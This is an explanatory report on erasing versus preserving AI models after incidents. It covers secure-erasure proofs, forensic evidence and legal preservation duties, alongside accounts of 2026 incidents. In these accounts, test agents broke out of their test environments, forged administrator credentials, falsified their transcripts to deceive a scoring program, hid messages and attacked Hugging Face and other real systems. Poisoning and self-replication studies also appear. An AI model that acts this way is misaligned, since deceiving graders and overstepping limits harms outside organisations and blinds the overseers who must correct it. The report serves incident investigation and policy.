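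Some arithmetic supports the second doubt. At 10 GB per device, a 2 TB model would need 200 devices, and many more if their owners sometimes switched them off. Each token's calculation would have to pass through all 200 in order. At 50 milliseconds per step, a token would take ten seconds and a 1,000-token reply nearly three hours. The program could avoid the delay by gathering the pieces on one set of powerful servers, but it would first have to obtain those servers, and their owners might notice.

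The evidence supports only part of the argument. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), a Palisade Research study, openly available models broke into vulnerable test servers and copied themselves there in full, and the copies then did the same to other servers. Copying is therefore realistic, at least for models much smaller than a trillion parameters and for poorly protected targets. The study does not show a model hiding a copy, waiting for its pursuers to lose interest and restarting. That part of the argument rests on what a capable adversary would have reason to do.

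This justifies searching every machine that a suspected model could reach, but not assuming that a hidden copy exists. Gruetzemacher notes that the only sure remedies are leaving containment in place indefinitely or replacing the infrastructure, and doubts that a society would do either unless the damage were close to existential. A single company can come much closer to a sure remedy, because it can rebuild the affected servers and replace their drives.

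### What deleting the training data does

A trained model does not need its training data to run. During training, each batch of text causes small changes to the weights. The weights retain these changes but not the text itself, except for passages the model has memorised. Deleting the dataset afterwards does not undo the changes, so authorities have sometimes ordered companies to delete models along with the data.

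Developers have tried to make models forget particular material through further training, known as unlearning. Early results suggested that the methods mostly hid the information. In 2024 Deeb and Roger retaught unlearned models some of the forgotten facts, and the models recovered 88% of their original accuracy on the other forgotten facts. The dependable way to remove a dataset's influence is to train a new model without it.

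Keeping the training data makes it possible to train a similar model, and the cost can be estimated. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. Training a model with a trillion parameters on ten trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁵ operations. A processor that sustains 400 trillion operations a second would need about 42 million hours. At $2 an hour, that would cost about $83 million. With 20,000 processors, it would take about 87 days.

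Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. If this one used 50 billion, the cost would fall to about $4 million, and the same processors would finish in just over four days. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported a comparable $5.6 million for training its V3 model in 2024. Unlike the $4 million, that figure includes the later training that teaches a model to carry out tasks. Neither includes staff or earlier experiments.

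Retraining would not reproduce the erased model exactly, because its starting values and the order of its data are partly random. The new model would probably misbehave in the same way if the fault came from the data or from badly designed rewards, but might not if the fault depended on chance. Deleting the data does little to stop a wealthy competitor from building a similar model, since much of the data comes from public sources.

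The case is stronger for removing data that could itself pass on the behaviour. Developers often train new models on text that older ones wrote. If a suspected model's transcripts enter the next training set, the new model may pick up the old one's habits, as the owl experiment suggests, especially if both share the same base. A model with access to the data store could also have planted material there.

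A rogue model with access to a training dataset might not need to add much to it to compromise models trained on it later. In 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that 250 poisoned documents could plant a hidden trigger in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and that larger models did not require more. The trigger only made the models produce gibberish, and more complicated behaviour may be harder to plant. But finding 250 documents among ten trillion tokens would be very hard, so it is better to restore the dataset from a version that predates the model's access.

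The developer does not have to destroy the transcripts to stop the model from running again. Transcripts can harm a later model only if someone trains on them, so the developer can label them, block them from training and keep them for investigators.

### Proving that a device is empty

A developer that has erased everything on its inventory may have to convince someone else. It can offer four kinds of evidence:

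| Evidence | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate | Someone took responsibility for sanitising a particular device | Errors, false entries and unlisted devices |
| Sampling | Failures are uncommon | One intact copy |
| Audit | The inventory, logs and procedures agree | Copies that left no record |
| Proof of secure erasure | A device has no room left for the model | Every other device |

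Sampling works much better within a drive than across drives. If a tenth of a drive's old data survived, checking 100 random places would miss all of it only about once in 38,000 tries, provided the drive returned its true contents. If 1% of 10,000 drives have a fault, testing 300 at random gives a 95% chance of catching at least one of the faulty drives. But if only one drive still holds the model, the same test has a 3% chance of finding it.

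A proof of secure erasure is the strongest of the four for a single machine, because it does not depend on trusting the machine. As in the basic test described earlier for drives, a checker fills the device with random numbers and reads them back. Perito and Tsudik, in *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure*, showed that this also works on a small computer running malicious software, provided that the checker knows exactly how much memory the device has, nobody has altered the device's hardware, and the device has no outside help during the test.

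The last condition is the hardest to meet in a data centre, because a compromised server could pass the random numbers to a neighbouring server, keep the model in its own memory and fetch the numbers back when the checker asks for them. Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024), in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, deal with this by timing the replies. The checker asks for the contents of random places in memory and rejects any answer that arrives too late to have come from the device itself.

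They also found that the checker can send a short seed instead of all the random data. The device calculates a long chain of values from the seed, each depending on earlier ones. A device that discarded some values to save space would have to recalculate them when the checker asked for them, and the chain makes this too slow. Bursuc and colleagues caution that their method proves only that the device has filled its memory. It does not guard against a laboratory looking for faint traces of the old contents.

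Practical tests are recent. In *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols*, Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua (2025) made the first experimental comparison, using small connected devices, and found that slow ones might take several seconds. AI servers have far more memory. *Memory Wipes*, by samdorey, describes how the engineering firm Amodo Design tried the method of Bursuc and colleagues on hardware with Nvidia H200 processors.

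The server's main processor could calculate about 41 million values a second, or 41,000 in the one millisecond allowed for a reply. The team therefore arranged the chain so that replacing a missing value would take at least 65,536 calculations. From these tests, the team estimated that wiping the working memory of one GB200 unit, a newer Nvidia system, would take 43 minutes.

Drives are much slower. The team's 1 TB flash drive was advertised as writing 4,000 MB a second, but the speed fell sharply after about 12 GB, and the average was close to 170 MB a second. At that rate, filling the 15 TB of storage in a GB200 system could take over 24 hours. The team must also wipe everything at once, or a compromised machine could move the data from one part to another ahead of the test.

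Up to about 1 GB would remain unwiped, because the machine needs some software to carry out the test. The model is 2,000 times too large to fit in that space, but an encryption key or a program that downloads the model again would fit easily.

Timing has another weakness when servers are close together. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, estimates that a server takes 70 to 200 billionths of a second to read its own memory and one or two millionths of a second to read another server's. The difference should be measurable, but Cankaya knows of no demonstration that uses it to tell two servers' memory apart.

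A developer handling its own incident has simpler options. It can unplug the server from the network, which meets the condition about outside help. It can then clear the memory by cutting the power, and destroy the drives. Proofs of erasure are more useful when the hardware is too valuable to destroy, or when an outside inspector does not trust the developer.

### Proving that there is no other copy

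All four kinds of evidence cover only devices that someone has identified. To show that no other copy exists, they would have to cover every storage device in the world, including those unknown to anyone connected with the incident. Inspecting the original cannot reveal whether it was copied, because copying a file does not change it.

A holder of ordinary digital data cannot prove that they have deleted it, because they could have kept a copy. Physicists have devised quantum encodings that make such proof possible, because nobody can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state. Model weights are ordinary digital data, so this method cannot be applied to them.

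*…but have the weights left the server?*, a commentary on the Hugging Face incident, nevertheless calls on OpenAI to demonstrate that its model did not leave a copy running elsewhere. Its author considers an escaped copy fairly unlikely and offers no evidence of one, but argues that the public should not have to take this on trust. No company could prove that its model left no copy, but it is reasonable to ask OpenAI to give independent experts the logs and let them judge how likely a copy is.

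The best evidence would be a complete record of what left the data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes devices that tap every cable between a cluster and the outside world and hash all the traffic. The developer keeps the traffic itself, and an auditor can later demand any part of it and check it against the hashes. If the record is complete, a transfer of 2 TB should be hard to hide.

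The taps cover only the cables they are attached to, and the developer would have to install them before the incident. An earlier version of the paper, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), leaves undeclared computers out of scope. A drive that someone carried out of the building would not appear in the record either.

A hidden copy does no harm until someone runs it, and that takes hardware. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that data and algorithms are easy to copy, while computing equipment is physical, so inspectors can detect, count and restrict it. Watching large data centres might therefore reveal a copy that storage searches missed. But this monitoring works best for the biggest models in their original form. The 2 TB model needs at least 25 processors with 80 GB of memory each, while its 4-bit version would fit on seven, few enough to rent without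 attracting attention.

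## Evidence that erasure would destroy, and what OpenAI kept in 2026

The files that could restore a suspected model are also the best evidence of what it did and why. A developer that erases them too early may never learn whether the model was pursuing its own goals, or whether the developer's other models would behave the same way. OpenAI and Anthropic each investigated serious incidents in the summer of 2026. Both kept the models involved and many records, but used them very differently.

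### What each item can show

Investigators of an ordinary computer break-in collect drives, memory and logs. An AI incident leaves more evidence, especially if it involves agents, models that carry out long tasks by issuing commands to software tools and reading the results. In 2025 the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, published an *AI Incident Response Framework* under which responders also collect prompts, model outputs, records of tool use and changes to an agent's memory.

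| Evidence | What it can show | How investigators can lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | How the model acts when someone reruns it, and what happens inside it | Erasure, or a lock that keeps researchers out |
| Transcripts | What the model read, wrote and did, in order | Automatic deletion, crashes or tampering |
| Tool and network logs | What happened on each machine, and which machines it contacted | Short retention periods, or an intruder with administrator access |
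| Prompts and settings | What the model had been told and allowed to do | Staff change them after the incident |
| Code and software versions | How the test really worked, and how to rebuild it | Updates and rebuilt servers |
| Working memory | Running programs, open connections and encryption keys | A power cut |

A transcript is the fullest record of a single run, containing the instructions, the model's written reasoning, each command and each result. The reasoning can reveal what a list of commands does not. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes an agent that described the attack on Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized" but noted that it still needed a solution to its task.

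The prompt can change how an investigator interprets the rest of the evidence. OpenAI told its agents to use only one specified weakness in a target program, so the agents that attacked Hugging Face broke a rule. In Anthropic's incidents, the models were wrongly told in their prompts that they had no internet access, and were given no limits on which systems they could attack. An investigator who had only the commands the models ran would see unauthorised break-ins in both cases.

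Software matters for a similar reason. OpenAI's agents worked hard to deceive a scoring program that they thought would check how they had found their answers. The scoring code shows that OpenAI's version made no such check.

When a long run outgrows the amount of text a model can read at once, the software replaces the earlier text with a summary. Anthropic paused one model's run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. The share of answers acknowledging that they might was near zero before one of these summaries and about 40% just after it. Investigators therefore need the exact text the model had in front of it at each step, including the summaries.

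Transcripts take up little space. If 1,300 long transcripts averaged ten million tokens each, at about 4 bytes a token, they would total 52 GB. One copy of a trillion-parameter model's weights takes up nearly 40 times as much.

### What logs cannot answer

Hugging Face's engineers reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that the final count was about 17,600 actions, most of which failed. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Forlini that the agents made every destructive request to the cloud service in a test mode that simulates actions without carrying them out.

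That could mean the agents were being careful, or that they were finding out what they had permission to destroy. The log looks the same either way. With the weights, an investigator could rerun the model from that point, tell it the simulated request had succeeded, and count how often it then made the real one.

A language model usually chooses each token partly at random, so it may act differently when it faces the same situation twice. A transcript records only one possible outcome, so an investigator has to rerun the model and count how often it behaves a certain way. If a model does something in 5% of reruns, an investigator needs 59 reruns for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

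The written reasoning helps, but models don't always write down everything that influences them. A log also can't show what a model would have done if the task had been easier, the instructions clearer or the opportunity for harm greater.

### Collecting the evidence

Responders should first switch off every automatic process that deletes data, because training software often keeps only the latest few checkpoints and logging systems discard old entries. This step takes a few minutes and destroys nothing.

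They should then collect whatever will disappear soonest. *Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving* (2002), by Brezinski and Killalea, lists the processor's registers and cache and the working memory first, then temporary files, drives, logs held on other machines, and finally backups.

If it is safe, responders should suspend a machine before powering it off. Many agents run in virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share a physical one. Software can freeze a virtual machine and write its memory to a file, which stops the agent and keeps the evidence. At 2 GB a second, saving 2 TB of memory takes about 17 minutes.

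Freezing the machine before cutting its network connection also prevents a malicious program from reacting to the disconnection. The 2012 edition of NIST's incident-response guide warns that such a program may notice a lost connection and respond by overwriting or encrypting the host's data. If the freeze fails, or the model is still attacking other systems from elsewhere, responders should cut the connection or the power anyway and accept any resulting loss of data.

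Freezing a virtual machine often doesn't work if the machine directly controls a graphics processor. Investigators can usually still get the weights, because those in the processor's memory should match a file on a drive. They can also recalculate the model's internal values later if they have the weights, the exact tokens and the same software. But they can't recover anything else that existed only in memory, such as a program that an intruder never saved to a drive.

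The saved memory may contain a working copy of the weights or the key that decrypts them, so responders have to inventory it and secure it as carefully as any checkpoint.

The next step is to take a forensic image of each drive. The image copies the data at every address, so it can include deleted files, which an ordinary backup misses because it copies only the files that the operating system lists. Speed matters more with flash drives because they may erase deleted data on their own while powered. Imaging a hard disk takes about as long as overwriting it, which is most of a day for a 20 TB disk.

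An image of an encrypted drive is useless without the key, so destroying the key is also the fastest way to lose evidence. Before using cryptographic erase, responders should check whether the same key protects any logs or transcripts.

The software calculates a hash of each image as it copies. If someone recalculates the hash a year later and gets the same result, the image has not changed since it was collected. A match does not rule out earlier changes. If an agent with administrator access edited a log on Sunday and responders copied it on Monday, the hash will be calculated from the edited version.

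For the chain of custody, NIST's 2012 guide recommends recording each item's serial number and location, the name and contact details of everyone who handled it, the time and time zone of each transfer, and where the item was stored. The 2025 edition, by Nelson and colleagues, still recommends that responders preserve a record of where incident data came from. Investigators should work on copies and leave the original image untouched.

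### The server that OpenAI cleaned on 5 July

OpenAI's incident shows how these steps work in a real emergency. The agents were taking cybersecurity tests that should have kept them off the internet. They could install software from Artifactory, a package server that OpenAI ran on its own network.

In May, agents in training began leaving one another messages on the server, and an OpenAI team noticed them late that month. By 26 June, some agents had gained administrator access to the server. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but staff on call advised there was no need to stop the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes these as missed warnings. In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

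Heavy use by the agents brought the server down late on 4 July. The next day, responders found an unauthorised user account and other signs that an intruder had taken control. They took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt server was running early on 6 July, and the tests resumed on 7 July.

The rebuild wiped the agents' messages from the live server as a side effect. OpenAI's timeline still dates the first file agents wrote to the old server to 20 April, and the first message to 12 May. The report doesn't identify the records behind those dates, but the preserved storage is the most likely source.

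Keeping the storage did not prevent the agents from breaking into Hugging Face, because the leaders handling the outage did not realise that the agents had been talking to one another. If someone had read the old messages before restarting the tests, OpenAI might have understood the problem four days before the break-in.

Wiping the server also failed to stop agents from setting up a new message board, which they did on 8 July by a slightly different method. OpenAI notes that the agents' model had been trained while the earlier board and the unintended internet access existed. The messages were gone, but the model may well have learned to look for such a board, and that habit would have been stored in its weights.

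Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible.

### Keys left where other agents could find them

The agents also attacked OpenAI's own network. On 13 July they stole the key that the package server used to sign administrator credentials, which let them forge new ones.

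On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found key material and code for forging credentials that earlier agents had left behind. Both were in a part of the live server's storage that users could read without logging in. The new agents used them to regain administrator access. They could forge a new credential whenever they wanted one, so they didn't need a more difficult break-in or a program hidden on the server.

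This was mainly a failure of detection. OpenAI worked out how the key had been stolen only during the investigation that began on 19 July, so before then its responders had no reason to look for leftover copies. Once they knew, replacing the signing key would make every copy useless for forging credentials, including any they had not found.

The storage from 5 July and the leftovers of 19 July held similar material, but only the storage was out of the agents' reach. Responders can therefore preserve evidence and still clean a live system by copying the files to isolated storage, checking the copy, and then removing the originals.

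OpenAI did something close to this with an account on an outside storage service, where the agents had kept files for their attacks. It began what it calls a controlled process to preserve and remove the publicly accessible files. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the preserved files and contacted the company, which had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. Hugging Face also reported that its investigation had found the same account and the name of OpenAI's package server.

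These matches connected the two investigations. Deleting the files immediately would have closed the leak just as well, but OpenAI would have lost its half of the matching evidence. Hugging Face's records might still have led to OpenAI eventually, because they contained the server's name. OpenAI announced its models' involvement on 21 July, and two days later two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, citing the incident as an example, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

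Other parts of the clean-up probably destroyed evidence. Responders shut down six groups of programs that the models had created, disabled 311 software repositories that the agents had used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts. They also reimaged the machines they knew to be compromised, replacing the contents of each system drive with a clean installation, and began rebuilding the cluster, its database and its storage. OpenAI does not say whether they took forensic images first.

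The report also does not identify who or what deleted storage volumes that the agents had created. The deletion happened at 17:11 UTC on 19 July, 26 minutes before responders began stopping the tests.

### What happened to the weights

OpenAI did not announce that it had erased the main model, an internal research model that it never intended to release. It locked the model away in stages:

| Date in 2026 | Step |
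|---|---|
| By 23 July | Staff report that all work using the model's family has stopped, and OpenAI locks the weights |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model and its derivatives |
| 28 July | OpenAI announces that it has deactivated and encrypted the model and barred researchers from it |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds one more checkpoint from the same family and shuts it down |
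| By 26 August | OpenAI has moved the family's checkpoints to restricted storage, removed copies from their original locations and begun rekeying |

The checkpoint came to light on 29 July, six days after the reported shutdown and one day after the public announcement. OpenAI describes it as "low-traffic", which suggests that it was still in occasional use. The announcement (OpenAI, 2026) concerned the main model, so it may have been accurate, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean that everything related was already off.

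Including derivative models was sensible, for the reasons given earlier. OpenAI does not say whether the locked checkpoints include the model that reused the keys on 19 July, which it says belongs to the same family as Astra, its next major model. GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the Hugging Face attack, stayed in public use with the safeguards that were absent from the tests.

According to the report, OpenAI removed "available copies" of the checkpoints from their original locations, but the report does not describe how OpenAI erased them. Simple deletion could have left the data recoverable. If the copies were encrypted, destroying the keys would have made them unreadable. The term "available copies" might also exclude backups and snapshots.

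Those details matter less for a quarantine than for a claim of total erasure, because OpenAI meant to keep the model. They still matter if someone who should no longer have access can read an old copy. In its two accounts of 26 August 2026, OpenAI said the weights were quarantined and rekeying had begun, but gave no completion date for the rekeying.

### What investigators learned without the model

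OpenAI brought in outside investigators during its own inquiry. Two researchers from METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days on site. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their findings.

They had about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the main message board, which OpenAI collected on 20 July. They used these to establish that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

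The records also changed the explanation of the attack. On 21 July, OpenAI had said the models were trying to obtain the test's solutions, but METR found that they were mostly trying to learn how the scoring program worked. Many agents already had a correct answer but mistakenly believed they would fail unless they appeared to have found it in the approved way. Hiding the answers better would not have removed this motive.

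The transcripts were not completely reliable. To fool the scoring program, the agents developed a way to make a transcript show one command while the machine ran another. METR found false entries of this kind in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All the entries seemed to be small tests, but a larger deception would have been harder to notice.

To check the transcripts against the board, the investigators picked 100 of its messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the activity on the board. Most transcripts were missing a small part, often because a system had been reset. The board might have been altered, because agents had gained administrator access before OpenAI copied it, but METR thinks this is unlikely.

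There was far too much material for three people to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, to search and summarise it. METR found that the model made mistakes and could not rule out that it had misled them deliberately. That is a good reason to keep the records after an inquiry ends, so that other people or a more trustworthy model can repeat the analysis.

Old transcripts can also show whether a new safeguard would have worked. OpenAI ran its current monitoring system on activity from the incident and concluded that the system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This test required only a record of what the main model had written, not the model itself.

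But the investigators could not run the main model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI told them its own researchers couldn't run it either. The investigators could therefore read what the agents did, but could not replay a decision with one detail changed. The agreed scope excluded the question of whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and the transcripts alone could not have settled it.

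OpenAI ran new experiments after the incident, which suggested that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during the test could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and software used for ChatGPT. The company does not name the model it tested, so the result is weak evidence about the quarantined model.

### How Anthropic found its incidents

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed the stored transcripts of 141,006 test runs, starting on 23 July. By the next day it had found three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The earliest dated from April. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that neither of the two organisations the company had managed to reach had noticed anything.

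That review missed some transcripts. In August, while gathering material for METR, staff found more runs with internet access, and one contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, Claude reviewed those, and the company found no other case as serious. If Anthropic had deleted its transcripts after six months, the January run would have been gone before staff found it.

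In July Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, meaning a mismatch between the models' behaviour and what their developers intend. The models had been told in their prompts that there was no internet access, and they had mostly written that the systems they attacked were part of a simulation.

In September the company revised this view. It now blamed biased reasoning, in which a model explains away inconvenient evidence, and recklessness. Anthropic also acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs from their own statements alone. It changed its mind after using four methods, three of which need the weights:

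| Method | Material needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Read the reasoning and actions | Transcripts | Models do not write down everything |
| Stop a run and ask the model questions | Transcripts and weights | The wording affects the answers |
| Edit a transcript and rerun the model from there | Transcripts and weights | The edited situation may be unrealistic |
| Examine the model's internal values | Transcripts and weights | The tools can give false explanations |

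### What rerunning the models revealed

In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and fifteen real systems installed it. The model kept writing that the internet around it was simulated.

Anthropic showed each piece of evidence from the run, without the history, to separate copies of the same model, which classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly acknowledged this kind of evidence in only about 1% of its actions. The model could therefore recognise a real system but seldom did so during the task.

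The researchers then edited the transcript just before the model committed to the upload. When they added signs that the internet was real, the share of reruns in which the model acknowledged that it might be rose from about 11% to 88%. With or without those signs, the model acted outside the test environment in about 45% of reruns. It stopped using the original route only when told explicitly that the system was live on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of reruns.

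A second model had looked much better in July. This internal research model attacked several outside systems, but stopped on its own after recognising the name of a real company. Anthropic had cited this as grounds for cautious optimism. When researchers reran the model from that point, for up to ten more actions each time, it backed off in only 5.5% of reruns. The original good behaviour may have been mostly luck, which nobody could have known from the transcript alone.

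Reruns of Claude Opus 4.7's attack on a real company suggest that clear instructions about permitted targets would probably have prevented it. The model had identified the company as real but treated the attack as allowed by the exercise. It acted against the company's system in about 69% of unedited reruns. Adding a record that the business had existed for years made almost no difference. A notice on the system forbidding access cut the figure to about 23%, and most of the remaining activity was harmless reading. An explicit ban from the operator cut it to zero.

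Examining the internal values was less conclusive. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 referred to a simulation, one tool detected a sign that the model represented its surroundings as real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence, because the tool can produce made-up explanations.

The company also used the old transcripts to test newer models. In reruns from the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, Mythos 5 held back about 23% of the time and its successor, Mythos 5.1, about 85%. The comparison covers only one step, and Mythos 5.1 was continuing another model's work, so the result does not predict how it would behave from the start.

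Anthropic was investigating its own products and relied heavily on AI models to grade the results. It has since signed an agreement for METR to investigate independently, initially for eight weeks. In July, Anthropic said it was discussing access that would let METR run the models as well as read the transcripts. METR did not have that access for OpenAI's main model.

OpenAI had good reason to be stricter, because its model had found previously unknown flaws in the software that confined it, and the company's engineers needed time to rebuild the research network. But researchers can rerun a model without giving it network access. In Anthropic's longer reruns, another model simulated the results of each command, so the model under study had no real system to attack. OpenAI could run similar experiments on an isolated machine for as long as it keeps the quarantined weights.

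## Legal duties to preserve and to delete

OpenAI probably also avoided legal trouble by quarantining its model. A US company that expects a lawsuit must keep the relevant evidence, which may well include a model's weights. But privacy law sometimes requires a company to delete logs, datasets or even a whole model.

### Legal holds

In the United States, a company must preserve evidence once it reasonably expects a lawsuit. Its lawyers then issue a legal hold, an instruction to keep certain material and switch off any process that would delete it. A federal judge set out this practice in 2003 in *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, an employment case in which the bank had lost emails and backup tapes.

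Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs the penalties for losing electronic evidence. A court can impose them only if a company lost data it should have kept because it didn't take reasonable steps to preserve it, and the data can't be restored or replaced. If the loss harms the other side, the court may order measures to repair the harm, such as letting the jury hear about the loss.

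The harshest penalties require proof that the company intended to deprive its opponent of the evidence. The court may then presume that the lost data were unfavourable, tell the jury to presume it, or decide the case against the company outright.

A single surviving copy therefore defeats an attempt to erase the model, but it may save the developer from a legal penalty.

A developer that erases weights to stop an attack in progress would have a reasonable defence, especially if it had tried containment first. The defence is weaker if the model was already off, because the developer could then have kept a copy safely. Cost is a poor excuse for not keeping one, since storing all 560 TB of checkpoints in the earlier example would cost about $13,000 a month at the storage price given above.

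Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is also a crime, punishable by up to 20 years in prison, even if the investigation has not yet started (18 U.S.C. § 1519). Hugging Face reported the July 2026 break-in to the FBI before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible, according to a letter to OpenAI published by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026).

In that letter, signed on 3 August, the attorneys general of 15 states asked OpenAI to preserve 11 categories of material and warned of penalties in court if it did not. The Next Web's *15 states want every record of the OpenAI agent* describes such a letter as the standard first step before litigation. A company that has received one can hardly argue later that it did not expect a lawsuit, even though the letter is not a court order.

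The letter asks for "all materials relating in any way to" the unreleased model, which is broad enough to include its weights, although the letter does not name them. OpenAI had already locked the weights in July, so it did not need to change how it handled them.

OpenAI's duty to preserve evidence probably began before the letter arrived. On 5 July, its responders thought a server inside the company had been compromised, so they had little reason to expect a lawsuit. By 20 July, they had found Hugging Face's credentials among the agents' files, and a lawsuit was easy to foresee. If OpenAI reimaged any compromised machines after that date without copying them first, the data lost from those machines is the most likely gap in its evidence.

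The attorneys general also asked OpenAI to stop all internal evaluations that prompt models to attempt advanced hacking until it shows that it can run them safely. An investigator who wanted to replay the attack with the quarantined model might have to run such a test, which the request would allow once OpenAI had shown this.

The Alabama Attorney General's Office then announced a subpoena, a binding demand for information, in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). California sued OpenAI on 16 November, asking a judge to order changes to the company's practices and make it give up profits from them, as Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

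California also alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The allegation concerns withholding evidence, not destroying it. OpenAI told Boone that it had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. The case is in a state court, so California's rules on lost evidence apply instead of Rule 37(e).

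### Incident laws in Europe, California and New York

A legal hold depends on the prospect of a lawsuit. Some AI laws impose duties after an incident whether or not anyone plans to sue, but these are mainly duties to report the incident rather than to preserve the model.

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to a ban on hasty erasure. It covers high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment or medical devices. After a serious incident, the provider must report to the authorities, usually within 15 days, and then investigate. It must inform the authorities before its investigation alters the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes.

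The provider has to inform the authorities but does not need their permission. The wording covers only alterations made as part of an investigation, so a developer could argue that it erased the weights to contain the danger. A regulator would probably find that unconvincing if a quarantine would have worked.

Under the Act's original timetable, Article 73 would apply from 2 August 2026. But the EU has moved to postpone the main rules on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Until those rules apply, Article 73 has little practical effect. The Act also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it probably would not have covered OpenAI's internal research model.

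The Act has separate rules for the most powerful general-purpose models. A voluntary code of practice accompanies these rules, and developers who sign it, as OpenAI did in 2025, agree to keep their documentation of a serious incident for at least five years. That documentation need not include the weights.

California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Jenner & Block's *California continues to lead on AI with new legislation and enforcement steps* gives the maximum penalty as $1 million per violation.

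SB 53 does not require a developer to preserve the model, its logs or its transcripts after an incident. Its main record-keeping rule requires a developer that redacts its published safety documents to keep the unredacted information for five years.

OpenAI did not have to report the July attack because it "did not meet the threshold", a state official told a hearing on 10 August, according to Mission Local. Most of the law's categories of reportable incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm. Another covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and occurs outside an evaluation designed to produce it.

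KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* concludes that the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. This is debatable because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not deception. Either way, the state would have had to show an increased risk of catastrophe.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 had a much better rule on records. It would have required developers to keep enough detail about their safety tests for outsiders to repeat them, for as long as the model was deployed and for five years afterwards. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law, which has no such rule.

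Ziosi (2026) writes in *Trust but Verify* that SB 53 is meant to generate evidence about AI risks to inform later policy. A law with that aim could reasonably require developers to keep the evidence. California may still add such a rule, because Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies in September 2026 to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*).

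### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would explicitly protect weights. Ted Lieu (D-California) and Nathaniel Moran (R-Texas) introduced it as H.R. 9917 on 23 July. The details below come from the sponsors' 13 July draft.

Under the draft, large AI companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users and shut it down. They would also have to report a covered incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The Department of Homeland Security could then order a company to take action proportionate to the danger.

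A company that receives an order must preserve the model's weights and telemetry (automatically collected records of its operation) "as soon as practicable". It must also notify users where it can and confirm that it has carried out the order. The department then checks compliance through an audit, an on-site inspection or another forensic review.

The bill is best read as providing for a model to be shut down and kept. Its shutdown powers do not mention erasure, and every order under them triggers the duty to preserve the weights. An official might argue that the department could still order erasure, because the list of actions it may order is not exhaustive, but a company could not obey that order and also preserve the weights.

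Violating an order could cost up to $20 million a day, compared with $2 million for other violations. It is unclear how the daily penalty would apply to erased weights. If the violation continues for as long as the weights are missing, 30 days would cost up to $600 million. If it ends when the erasure finishes, the penalty might cover only one day. The draft also forgives minor violations that a company corrects within 30 days, but a company that has erased its only copy could not correct the violation.

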